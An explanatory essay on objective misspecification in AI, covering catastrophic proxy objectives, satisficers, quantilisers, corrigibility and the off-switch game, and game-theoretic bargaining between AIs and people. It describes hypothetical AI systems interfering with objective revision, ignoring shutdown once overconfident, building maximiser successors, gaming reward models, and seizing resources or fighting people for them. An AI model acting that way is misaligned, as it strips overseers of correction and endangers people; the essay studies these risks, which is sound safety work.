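Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot simply improves its score until it can't improve it any more. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser more generally, in terms of what it does to the world. They begin with a probability for each possible state of the world before the optimiser acts. The optimiser takes these probabilities, an objective g and a strength k, and produces new probabilities. It must meet four requirements:

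1. When k is 0, the probabilities don't change.
2. As k increases, the average score under g never goes down.
3. As k grows without limit, the chance of a score above any given level short of the highest approaches 100%.
4. As k grows without limit, the average score approaches the highest score.

The last two requirements are equivalent when scores have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in all of the paper's results. The definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the system, whereas Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally. The planner that keeps the best of several random splits of the water fits the definition if k counts the extra splits it tries.

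Another example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This moves probability from lower-scoring states to higher-scoring ones, and moves more of it as k grows.

Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People most want both trains to go straight on. Turning either train delays it, and turning both causes a crash. The agent's objective matches people's preferences except that it scores the crash highest. The two columns of values below come from Cross and colleagues, and the probabilities follow from the Boltzmann formula if all four states are equally likely at first.

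| State | Value to people | Agent's score | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 70% | 99.3% |
| Average value to people | | | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

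The agent is barely worse than chance at k = 1, and someone watching it might not notice anything wrong, but at k = 50 it nearly always crashes the trains. Its objective stays the same as k increases, just as the water planner's did when it tried more splits.

### How much disagreement lets a catastrophe through?

Cross and colleagues call an objective catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives the average value to people down to the lowest level possible. This must happen for every optimiser that fits their definition and for all starting probabilities. They imagine researchers who can't copy human values exactly into an agent, but can guarantee that its objective differs from those values in at most a fraction β of all states. They ask how small β must be to rule out every catastrophic objective.

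If people don't give any state a perfect value of 1, a catastrophic objective can pass whenever β allows disagreement on even one state. The proof constructs an objective that matches human values in every state except the worst, which it scores as 1. The railway agent is an example, since its objective differs from human values in one of four states. A junction with 20 switches would have 1,048,576 states, so researchers would have to keep disagreement below about one in a million, which would require getting every state right.

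When people consider more states perfect, an objective must differ from their values on more states to be catastrophic. If people value some states at exactly 1, a catastrophic objective must lower the score of every one of them and raise the score of the worst state. Otherwise a perfect state would tie for the top score, and some optimisers would choose it. With 1,000 states, 50 of them perfect, a catastrophic objective must differ from people's values on at least 51 states, or 5.1%. This second theorem assumes that people assign at least three different values.

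The world isn't a short list of states, so Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous set of states, where each state might be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Here the researchers guarantee that the agent's score is close to the human value in nearly all the states they might sample. However strict they make "close" and "nearly all", some catastrophic objective meets the guarantee. This objective has a very thin spike at the worst state for people, where the agent's score rises to 1. Random tests almost never land on the spike, but a strong optimiser ends up there because it searches for the highest score.

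Cross and colleagues admit that this objective is "not particularly natural", and they expect that the most natural objective to pass a strict test would suit people well. Their theorem shows only that such a test can't give a complete guarantee. It doesn't show how often a catastrophic objective would pass.

A better guarantee would limit how far the agent's score can differ from the human value in any state. If the limit is 0.1, the state the agent scores highest can be at most 0.2 worse for people than their own favourite, because the agent can overrate its choice by 0.1 and underrate theirs by 0.1. This rules out the crash at the junction. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, acknowledges that a limit of this kind filters out the worst objectives. It also says that enforcing the limit is doubtful, since one bad state that nobody has examined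 is enough to break it.

### Caring about everyone and still doing harm

Neth points out that a proxy can go wrong in ways other than leaving attributes out. It might include every attribute but weigh them too simply, such as by adding them up as if they were equally important. Or it might track something people don't value, such as a step count, because it usually goes along with something they do value, such as health. Theorem 1 does cover the step count, though, because its proof doesn't require people to value the attributes in the proxy. If steps compete with health for resources, health falls to its minimum.

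Cross and colleagues' third model deals with wrong weights. Its agent cares about every attribute people care about and, other things being equal, prefers more of each, but it may trade one for another at different rates from people. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. Cross and colleagues show that when the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, for every state on the frontier, some objective of this kind drives the world there. People could therefore end up with the worst state on the frontier, but not with one that wastes resources.

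In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Better ingredients mean fewer meals on the same budget. For some trade-off between the two, the agent's best plan is to serve as many meals as it can and give up on satisfaction entirely.

The same thing happens with the water planner. Suppose its score is the factory's output plus 0.4 for every unit of water the village gets. The village's water counts towards the score, but the village still gets nothing, because even the last unit of water adds about 0.5 to the factory's output. If each unit for the village added 1 to the score instead, the village would get 75 units.

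The shape of the objective matters as well as the weight it gives the village. If the village's first units of water counted for much more than later ones, even a small weight would get it some water. For example, suppose the planner values the village's water by the same square-root rule as the factory's output, but with a tenth of the weight. The village then gets about 1 unit of the 100, which may not be enough to keep anyone alive.

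*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* suggests that each attribute could represent one person's welfare. An agent that prefers each person to be better off, other things being equal, could still sacrifice one person completely for the others. Fairness requires a further condition, such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone.

Driving the world to the worst possible state is harder for an agent like this. The restaurant agent, for example, still serves meals. Reaching the worst state requires a possible state that is neither better nor worse on every attribute than any other, and Cross and colleagues don't consider that very natural.

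An objective that counts everything can also go wrong by treating means as ends. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she likes vegetables. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1, and an end worth a large number M. An agent can reach the end only by passing through the means, and then has to wait a long time in the ordinary state before it can try again.

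Suppose the wait is about 100 steps and M is 100. An agent that keeps making the trip earns roughly 1 point per step on average. Suppose also that its objective wrongly credits the means with 5 points, a twentieth of M. The agent then stays at the means for ever, because that scores 5 at every step. This seemingly small error gives people −1 at every step, the worst average possible in this world.

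### From possible to likely

How much danger catastrophic objectives pose depends partly on how likely training is to produce one, and Cross and colleagues leave open which objectives training tends to produce. Even if training favours simple objectives, as one might guess, that doesn't settle how likely each one is, because an objective's simplicity depends on the language we use to describe it. They note that the choice of language can make the probability of a given objective as high or as low as we like.

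*But exactly how complex and fragile* raises the objection that learned values may go wrong much less badly than written ones. Someone writing a description of a face may forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on many faces usually produces something very like a face. If human values are similar, a learned objective that is slightly off might still lead to a good world. This is a fair objection to examples in which a designer forgets an item on a list. It is weaker when the optimiser is strong, because the highest-scoring outcome it can find may be unlike anything in the training examples.

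According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), whether such a search does harm depends on how common very large errors in the proxy are compared with very large amounts of what we really want. As these errors become more common, pushing the proxy higher becomes useless and then harmful. For example, a manager who reads a thousand reports and picks the project with the best one will probably get a good project if the reports contain only modest exaggerations. If a few reports are wildly exaggerated, the manager will probably pick one of those projects instead. The spike in the continuous model is an extreme case, with an enormous error in a tiny part of the world.

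In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue directly about how likely catastrophe is when an objective scores only outcomes and never changes. An agent that acts at random is a useful baseline because it is normally harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. But a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and hardly any such rearrangement would suit us. The paper defines a catastrophic outcome as one that falls below a threshold between these two cases.

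The paper then examines how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe, measured as the number of bits designers would need to send. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends towards catastrophe unless the designers provide an impractically large amount of information. The same conditions imply that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

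This result comes much closer than the existence theorems to a prediction of what we should expect, but it relies on two assumptions that people could reasonably dispute. The first is that an arbitrary goal, pursued very well, nearly always leads to a world far worse than today's. The second is that once we know what the designers want, their objective contains no further information about the environment the agent will act in. Real designers know something about that environment and can close the loopholes they foresee. How much this helps depends on how many of a very capable agent's options they could have foreseen. The result also doesn't cover objectives that score an agent's actions directly, such as those that reward it for imitating people.

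## How the outcome changes when the objective is written differently

The water planner leaves the village dry because its objective counts only the factory's output. If we keep the 100 units of water and the exact search but change the objective, the village gets half the water, a fixed ration, a few units by luck, or still nothing, depending on the new objective.

| Objective | Village's water | Factory's output |
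|---|---|---|
| Factory's output only | 0 | 100 |
| Factory's output plus the village's, weighted 0.1 | 0.99 | 99.5 |
| The same, weighted 1 | 50 | 70.7 |
| Weighted 0.9, with output proportional to water | 0 | 100 |
| Factory's output, with at least 30 units for the village | 30 | 83.7 |
| Any factory output of 90 or more | 0 to 19 | 90 to 100 |
| A random pick from the top tenth of splits | 5 on average | 97.5 on average |
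| Factory's output, until people revise the objective | Depends on how often they check | Depends on how often they check |

### Giving the village a weight

Suppose the village turns water into output by the same square-root rule as the factory, and the planner maximises 10√x + L × 10√v, where x is the factory's water, v is the village's, and L is the weight on the village. At the best split, the last unit of water adds the same amount to the score in both places. It adds 5/√x at the factory and 5L/√v in the village, so v = L²x. Since x and v sum to 100, the village gets 100L²/(1 + L²) units.

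The village gets 50 units of water when the weight L is 1, 20 when L is 0.5, and 0.99 when L is 0.1. The formula squares L, so cutting it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the village's water about fiftyfold.

If output is simply proportional to water, the score becomes x + Lv. When L is below 1, even at 0.99, each unit of water adds more to the score at the factory, so the village gets nothing, and when L is just above 1 the village gets everything. If a designer meant to set L to 1 but set it 10% too low or too high, the village would get 0 or 100 units. Under the square-root rule, the same mistake would leave it with about 45 or 55.

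A weight on the village's output still works when the search improves, but its weakness is how that output is measured. If the planner reads the output from a meter, a stronger search may find a way to change the reading that takes fewer resources than supplying the villagers.

### Fairness as a penalty on inequality

Designers who want fairness could borrow a formula from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed one to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, i and j, with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, the value to person i is:

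Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The weight α applies when i has less than j, and the weight β applies when i has more. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is no stronger than envy, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose i alone divides the water, and each side's payoff is the amount it receives. Giving away one unit lowers i's payoff by one and narrows the gap by two, which reduces i's penalty for being ahead by 2β. If β is above one half, i therefore gains by giving until the shares are equal. Giving more than that would lower i's payoff and add envy, so i divides the water equally. If β is below one half, i keeps everything.

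In one set of experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of dividers gave nothing, about 20% gave half, and the other 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these results refute the prediction that people give either half or nothing, and suggest a penalty that grows faster as the gap widens. This change would also help a designer, because a small error in β would no longer switch the planner from sharing equally to sharing nothing.

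The version for more than two parties averages the penalty over all the others. With n parties, giving one unit to a poorer party narrows the planner's gap with that party by two and with each of the others by one. The gaps shrink by n in total, which reduces the penalty by βn/(n − 1), so giving is worthwhile only if β exceeds (n − 1)/n. A planner with β at 0.6 would share equally with one village but give nothing to either of two, and a designer who had tested it with only one village would not have seen this.

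The envy term can also do damage. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that someone whose envy weight, α, is 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer person's payoff by 1.25 dollars. If the village found a spring and then had more water than the factory, a planner with this term might use up factory water to spoil the spring. A designer should probably set α to zero, because this behaviour is closer to malice than to fairness.

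The formula also doesn't settle who belongs in the comparison. Fehr and Schmidt treat this as an empirical question for people, and cite evidence that workers in firms without unions compare themselves only with their own firm and colleagues. For a machine, somebody has to choose who is included. The fairness term ignores a village that is left out, however large β is. Somebody also has to choose what to equalise, because giving a factory the same amount of water as five thousand people is equal only in an odd sense.

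### Floors and priorities

A simpler rule guarantees the village 30 units. The planner then sends exactly 30, because a thirty-first would lower the factory's output and wouldn't count towards the objective. The allocation counts as fair because the planner follows the rule.

The floor lowers the factory's output from 100 to 83.7, so the planner can gain up to 16.3 points by finding a way to satisfy the wording of the rule with less water. If the rule requires 30 units on average over the year, the planner could flood the village in spring and cut off its water in summer. If the rule counts deliveries, the planner could deliver water that nobody can drink. A stronger search is better at finding such plans. Even if the planner delivers the water as intended, the ration becomes outdated if the village doubles in size.

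Instead of listing floors one by one, designers might tell the system to leave everything its objective doesn't mention as it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, every gain in the objective would then be a gain for people, provided the objective values the attributes it does mention as people do. They also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. The rule would preserve existing shortages too, so a village with 5 units today would still have 5.

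Another approach is to rank the objectives. A planner that maximises a weighted sum will always sacrifice the village for a large enough gain in factory output. With a ranked, or lexicographic, objective, the planner compares plans on the first item and looks at the second only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. If "the village has 30 units" comes first, the planner will not give up those units for any gain in output.

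*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five objectives for an agent: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and, last, earning a bounded reward for its task. The paper proves that in a one-round game about an off switch, an agent with exactly this ranking is corrigible, meaning it is willing to let people correct it or shut it down. For agents that learn the objectives imperfectly and can create further agents, the paper proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

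The paper presents this as a qualification of the orthogonality thesis, since designers who impose such constraints can build only a limited set of objectives. But this limit comes from the designers, so it is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to adopt the ranking by itself.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a different argument for ranked objectives. It considers a machine that learns about shutdown from examples of people's preferences, and whose objective adds together separate terms for shutdown and for everything else. The machine learns to prefer whichever choice is more common in the examples, so it tends to favour being off or being on regardless of the situation. The paper offers this as an explanation of why it is hard to build a machine that is both useful and willing to shut down, and uses a two-layer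 ranking to avoid this problem.

Ranking has its own danger, because even a trivial improvement in the top item outweighs everything below it. If "more water for the village" came first, with no upper limit, the factory would get nothing. The top items need to be things a planner can finish, like delivering 30 units or obeying a command to stop.

### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any outcome that meets a threshold. If the water planner only has to reach a factory output of 90, the factory needs 81 units of water and the village could have the other 19. How much the village gets depends on how the planner searches. A planner that starts with an empty factory tank and adds water until output reaches 90 leaves the village all 19 units. One that tries random splits until it finds an acceptable one leaves 9.5 units on average. One that first finds the maximum output, 100, and accepts it because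 it meets the threshold leaves the village no water.

All three have met their objective. The threshold removes the planner's reason to take the last 19 units but gives it no reason to leave them, so the planner is still indifferent to the village. The threshold does make kindness easier to add, because the planner could follow a second rule in the village's favour and still meet its objective.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) builds on that possibility by giving agents a target set instead of a single threshold. A shopper's target might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent keeps its expected totals inside the target set and uses separate safety and performance criteria to choose among the ways of doing so, without combining the different measures into one score. A water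 planner with a target output of 85 to 90 could leave the village between 19 and about 28 units. A safety criterion that favoured the village would select 28, but someone would still have to write that criterion.

Thresholds can fail in other ways. A threshold of 99 leaves at most 2 units for the village. A modest threshold can also be dangerous if the planner has to be nearly certain of reaching it. Villagers who might one day shut the pipeline threaten an output of 90 just as they threaten an output of 100, and the planner could reduce that risk by removing them.

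### Drawing from the top tenth

A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. It ranks the actions by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction. If the base distribution reflected how likely a person would be to take each action, the quantiliser would be a compromise between copying people and maximising the objective. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

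Taylor proved that a quantiliser drawing from the top tenth causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and at most 100 times as much if it draws from the top hundredth. The top tenth contains a tenth of the base distribution's probability, so drawing only from there makes any action at most 10 times as likely as before. The limit holds even if all the harmful actions are in the top tenth, and however badly the objective misjudges them. According to MIRI, quantilising is also the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

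In the water example, if the base distribution makes every split equally likely, the top tenth of splits leave the village between 0 and 10 units. The village gets less than 1 unit in 1% of random splits and in 10% of the quantiliser's, a tenfold increase, which is the most the guarantee allows. But if the villagers need at least 10 units to survive, they die in 10% of random splits and in all of the quantiliser's. That is also a tenfold increase, so the guarantee holds even though the villagers are certain to die.

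The villagers would do much better with a different base distribution, such as one based on human planners who always leave the village between 20 and 60 units, with every amount equally likely. The quantiliser would then leave between 20 and 24. Its objective still doesn't count the villagers, so they would get this water because of the human planners' habits.

The fraction is hard to choose. With uniform random splits, drawing from the top half gives the village 25 units on average and the factory an output of 86.2. Drawing from the top hundredth gives the village half a unit on average and the factory an output of about 99.7. To choose a safe fraction, designers need to know how much harm the base distribution does on average, including kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

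Taylor also found that ordinary quantilisers behave badly when they act repeatedly. Suppose the village can survive one or two days with less than 10 units, but not three in a row. Random splits would cause three such days in a row once in a thousand attempts. A quantiliser that draws from the top tenth each day causes them every time, because the tenfold limit applies to each day separately and so allows a thousandfold increase over three days.

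Recent work on robots shows the same difficulty in choosing how strongly to optimise. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies systems that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A separate program scores 75 candidate movements. The simplest method picks the one with the highest score, but that score may be high only because the program overestimated the movement. A softer method picks at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely to be chosen.

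Without any scoring, the robot completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. The better soft settings raised this by eight or nine percentage points, while a very soft setting lost most of that gain. No single setting was best on both safe completion and safety violations for every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest. Experiments on robots this weak can't test the worry about superintelligence, but they do test whether designers can find the right amount of softness in advance, and the results were only partly encouraging.

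Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs like quantilisers because they might be easier to redirect once people notice a mistake in the objective. It's less clear how to make a quantiliser, because a large neural network doesn't come with a list of actions and a base distribution. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, regards training one as an open problem.

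### Would a satisficer build a maximiser?

Yudkowsky thinks satisficing would not last. He argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a satisficer accepts any plan that reaches its threshold, including building a maximiser or rewriting its own code to become one. He compares the satisficer to a very lazy person who can create hard-working genies, and might do so because it is the laziest option. The water planner that needs an output of 90 could give control of the valves to a planner that gets 100.

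This shows only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. It might instead set the factory's valve to 81 units, which passes the same test and is easier. Delegation seems more attractive for hard tasks. A satisficer told to cure a disease might well find that building a better problem-solver is the easiest acceptable plan.

Even a small tendency to build a maximiser would matter if the step were irreversible. A satisficer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of building one on any given day would have about a 97% chance of doing so within ten years. So I think Yudkowsky is right that a threshold alone is not a stable form of safety, though only in the sense that nothing prevents the satisficer from building a maximiser.

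Quantilisers partly address the risk that a system will build a maximiser to do its work. As MIRI explains, maximising may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilise. If human planners would build a maximiser in one decision out of a million, a quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of their choices would do so in at most one out of 100,000. This protection again depends on the base distribution. Engineers often hand difficult problems to optimisation software, so a distribution that copied them might make building a maximiser quite likely.

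Designers could also write a rule about successors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires any agent that the system creates to respect shutdown commands too. Such a rule has to cover every way of creating a successor, including persuading a person to build one. Otherwise, as with other rules, a planner could obey its wording while defeating its purpose.

Yudkowsky has two further arguments that don't depend on what a satisficer would do. First, an objective with limits on space, time and effort needs extra machinery, so training is more likely to produce one without those limits. Second, an easygoing AI that can't solve hard problems earns less than one that can, so companies have a commercial reason to replace it. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another.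 If one company stopped there, others would keep going.

Writing the objective differently doesn't answer the commercial argument, because that argument is about which objectives developers choose. Governments could change that choice, and Yudkowsky mentions an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The argument is also weaker for tasks where improving on an adequate result adds little value. A water company, for example, might gain very little from the last 10 points of output and lose a great deal if the village sued.

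### Objectives that people revise

Designers usually revise an objective after writing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting people observe the world at regular intervals, then switch the robot off, keep its proxy, or give it a new one. They first show that if people know only that the robot will increase its proxy, the best way to guard against the worst case is to switch it off immediately, because it might otherwise destroy a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy.

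A better result holds if the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an attribute the proxy leaves out only to put the freed resources into the proxy. People should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those where a little more of the resource currently does the most good. Improving this proxy is certain to help people for a while, and before the benefit runs out, they reassess and choose a new one.

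The content recommender's objective should include revenue and engagement at first, because they start out easier to raise than the other two attributes. Once all four attributes are equal, none deserves priority. The robot has then reached the best possible state, so people should stop it.

The guarantee requires the robot to move slowly compared with people's reactions. Suppose the factory starts with 10 units of water and the village with 90, and people value the two outputs equally. Total output is 126.5 and would reach its maximum of 141.4 if the water were split evenly. A planner that shifts 5 units a day towards the factory reaches the even split after eight days. People who check every four days can stop it then. If they check every ten days, they stop it when the factory has 60 units, with hardly any loss.

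A planner that shifts 45 units a day empties the village in two days, and the total falls to 100. By the first check on day four, the village has been dry for two days. People can send the water back, but some villagers may already have died of thirst.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. At each step, the robot may trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, and must hold all the others fixed. They acknowledge that both methods would be difficult to implement. The combination also needs a robot that doesn't interfere with people's ability to revise its objective. But a planner whose only objective is factory output has a reason to interfere, since a revision would lower expected output.

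### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes a way to remove that reason in *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would be uncertain what those preferences are and would learn about them from what people do. A person who reaches for the off switch then gives the machine evidence that it is about to do something people don't want.

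Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out the basic case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A machine can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the planner thinks a new pipeline has a 60% chance of being worth 40 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −50. Going ahead is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, they will allow the good pipeline and stop the bad one. Waiting is then worth 24 on average, the most of the three options, so the planner's own objective leads it to wait.

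The incentive weakens as the planner grows more confident. If it becomes 95% sure that the pipeline is good, going ahead is worth 35.5 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 38. The planner then does better by ignoring the person if they decide wrongly more than about 6% of the time, compared with 45% in the first case. At the end of this process, a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people and gains nothing by listening to them. Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

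That would be harmless if the machine had learned the right preferences. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), gives examples in which programmers make a mistake in the range of preferences the machine considers. The machine then becomes confident of something false and no longer learns anything useful from an order to shut down. A list of possible objectives can be incomplete, just as a single objective can. If the water planner's list of possible human preferences left out concern for the village, the planner would never learn to take that concern into account, however much the villagers protested.

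Russell's approach still seems better than a fixed objective, because the list can be much broader than any single objective and the machine can treat it as incomplete. But the machine has to learn from the right people. A planner that learns only from the factory's owner will give the village's interests about as much weight as the owner does.

### Making a gamble less attractive

Some researchers have looked for an objective that would limit the damage even if an AI cared nothing for people. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, so that they would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. People could often pay such an AI not to rebel, because it might prefer a modest but reliable payment to a risky attempt. Forethought argues that an AI with good aims would still be useful after this training.

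The water planner already has this kind of objective, because the factory's output rises with the square root of its water. A guaranteed 40 units gives an output of 63.2, while a half-chance of all 100 units gives an average of only 50. Yet the planner takes all the water when nobody can stop it. If the villagers could resist, and offered it 40 units in exchange for keeping the other 60, it would accept if its chance of seizing everything was below about 63% and fight if the chance was higher.

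## Game theory on when a self-interested optimiser treats others fairly

A planner whose objective gives the villagers no weight may still leave them 60 units of water because they could resist. We can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much protection people can get from such an optimiser and what would remove it. Suppose for simplicity that the planner and the village each care only about getting as much water as they can.

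### A single offer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Suppose the planner offers the village some whole number of the 100 units, and no water flows to anyone unless the villagers open a gate on their land. The two sides will never deal with each other again.

We solve the game by starting with the last move, the villagers' choice. They can take the planner's offer or get nothing, so they accept even 1 unit. The planner foresees this, offers 1 unit and keeps 99. Refusing an offer of nothing gains the villagers nothing, so they might also open the gate for that, in which case the planner keeps all 100. Economists call these outcomes subgame-perfect equilibria, which means that neither side could do better by changing its plan at any stage of the game.

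The villagers might announce that they will refuse any offer below 50 units. If the planner believed them, it would offer 50. But if it offered 1 unit, they would have to give up that unit to carry out the threat, so a planner that knows they want only water ignores the announcement. They could make the threat credible by fitting a lock that opens only for 50 units, provided they do so before the planner finds a way to commit itself to offering 1.

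The villagers would also get more if they disliked unequal outcomes. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, villagers with an envy weight of 1 would refuse any offer below 34 units, because being so far behind the planner would bother them more than the water would please them. The planner would then offer 34, even though its objective doesn't include fairness. Human players often refuse small offers, so a selfish proposer has reason to be more generous to them than to another payoff maximiser.

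### Dealing with the same partner again

Fair dealing can also arise when the same two parties keep meeting. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), gives payoffs for a sale without an enforceable contract. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If only one keeps the bargain, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two self-interested traders both cheat, though both would have done better by being honest.

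Suppose the traders repeat the sale with no known end, and each is honest until the other cheats, then cheats forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. δ is higher for patient traders and for traders who are likely to meet again.

- Staying honest is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ).
- Cheating now is worth 5 today and 1 in every later round, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

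Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. So two selfish traders can deal honestly if they value the next round at least half as much as this one. But if they know which round will be the last, both will cheat in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both cheat from the start.

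The result also depends on the partner being able to punish cheating. If the villagers have no way to stop supplying the planner, it can cheat and collect 5 in every round, which is better than 3 however patient it is. Suppose instead that the villagers' retaliation limits a cheating planner to x per round. Honesty is at least as good as cheating only if δ ≥ 2/(5 − x). The required δ is one half when x is 1 and two thirds when x is 2. Once x reaches 3, no amount of patience is enough. A stronger planner may be able to raise x by finding other suppliers or by building up a reserve before it cheats.

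Lasting cooperation can still be unfair. Suppose the planner cheats every second round and the villagers always keep the bargain. The planner averages 4 per round and the villagers average 1.5. If the villagers' only alternative is permanent mutual cheating, which gives them 1 per round, they will accept this arrangement if they are patient enough. Permanent mutual cheating also remains an equilibrium at every level of patience, so repetition makes honest dealing possible but not certain.

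### How much the weaker side can bargain for

John Nash proposed a way to predict the terms of a bargain. He required that the parties waste nothing, that parties in identical positions get identical shares, and that the result not depend on the units we use to measure payoffs or change when we remove options the parties would not have chosen. The only rule that meets these conditions is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

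If the planner can get a units alone and the village can get b, the planner's share x maximises (x − a)(100 − x − b), which gives x = (100 + a − b)/2. The table assumes that the village can get nothing alone, so b = 0.

| What the planner can get alone | Planner's share | Village's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 25 |
| 90 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The planner follows the same rule in every row, which gives each side what it could have had alone plus half of whatever the agreement adds. The agreement adds 100 units in the top row and nothing in the bottom one. The split in the top row looks fair because it is equal, but it comes from this rule. The rule doesn't take the villagers' needs into account, so a village of five thousand people gets no more than a village of five.

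A side's fallback may be to fight. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would expect 40% from a war, which leaves 20% to bargain over, and Nash's rule would give each side half of everything. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they would expect 72% from a war and people would expect 8%, so the rule would give them 82% and 18%. If the AIs were certain to win and the war destroyed only 1%, people would get 0.5%, because they could bargain only with the damage they could cause.

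The planner's share also depends on how much it values each extra unit of water. If it values the square root of its water, while the village still values every unit equally and neither can get anything alone, the planner gets 33 units and the village gets 67. The planner gets less because its first units are worth the most to it, so it has more to lose if the talks fail. This is another reason to think Forethought's risk-averse AIs would be easier to bargain with.

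### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The villagers may also have work to offer, even if the planner could do it better. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, an economic result known as Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries in the essay about sunlight that MIRI republished. Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4 hours. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either job. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

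| | Freedonia's hours | Sylvania's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes everything for itself | 26 | 50 |
| Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. If one hot dog trades for 2 buns, Freedonia does better to buy hot dogs than to make them, and Sylvania does better to sell them.

Yudkowsky objects to relying on this law because the calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could easily seize Sylvania's fields, and they would save it three hours, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. He points out that the law did not protect horses from the glue factory once cars had replaced them, because a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. The law also did not guarantee that Europeans would profit more from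 trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. To buy sunlight from a superintelligence, people would have to use the light to make something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light itself, and he thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, but their analysis allows the same outcome. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task. It can copy itself, so it isn't short of time, but it might be short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and their work frees chips for finding primes. If energy is scarce, people use up energy the AI needs. It would then find more primes by doing the maintenance itself, seizing the power supply and letting people starve.

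The disagreement is therefore mostly about which resource will run short. Chips may well be the limit for some time. But an AI that is short of chips has a reason to build more factories, which need energy and land, so Yudkowsky's case seems more likely in the long run.

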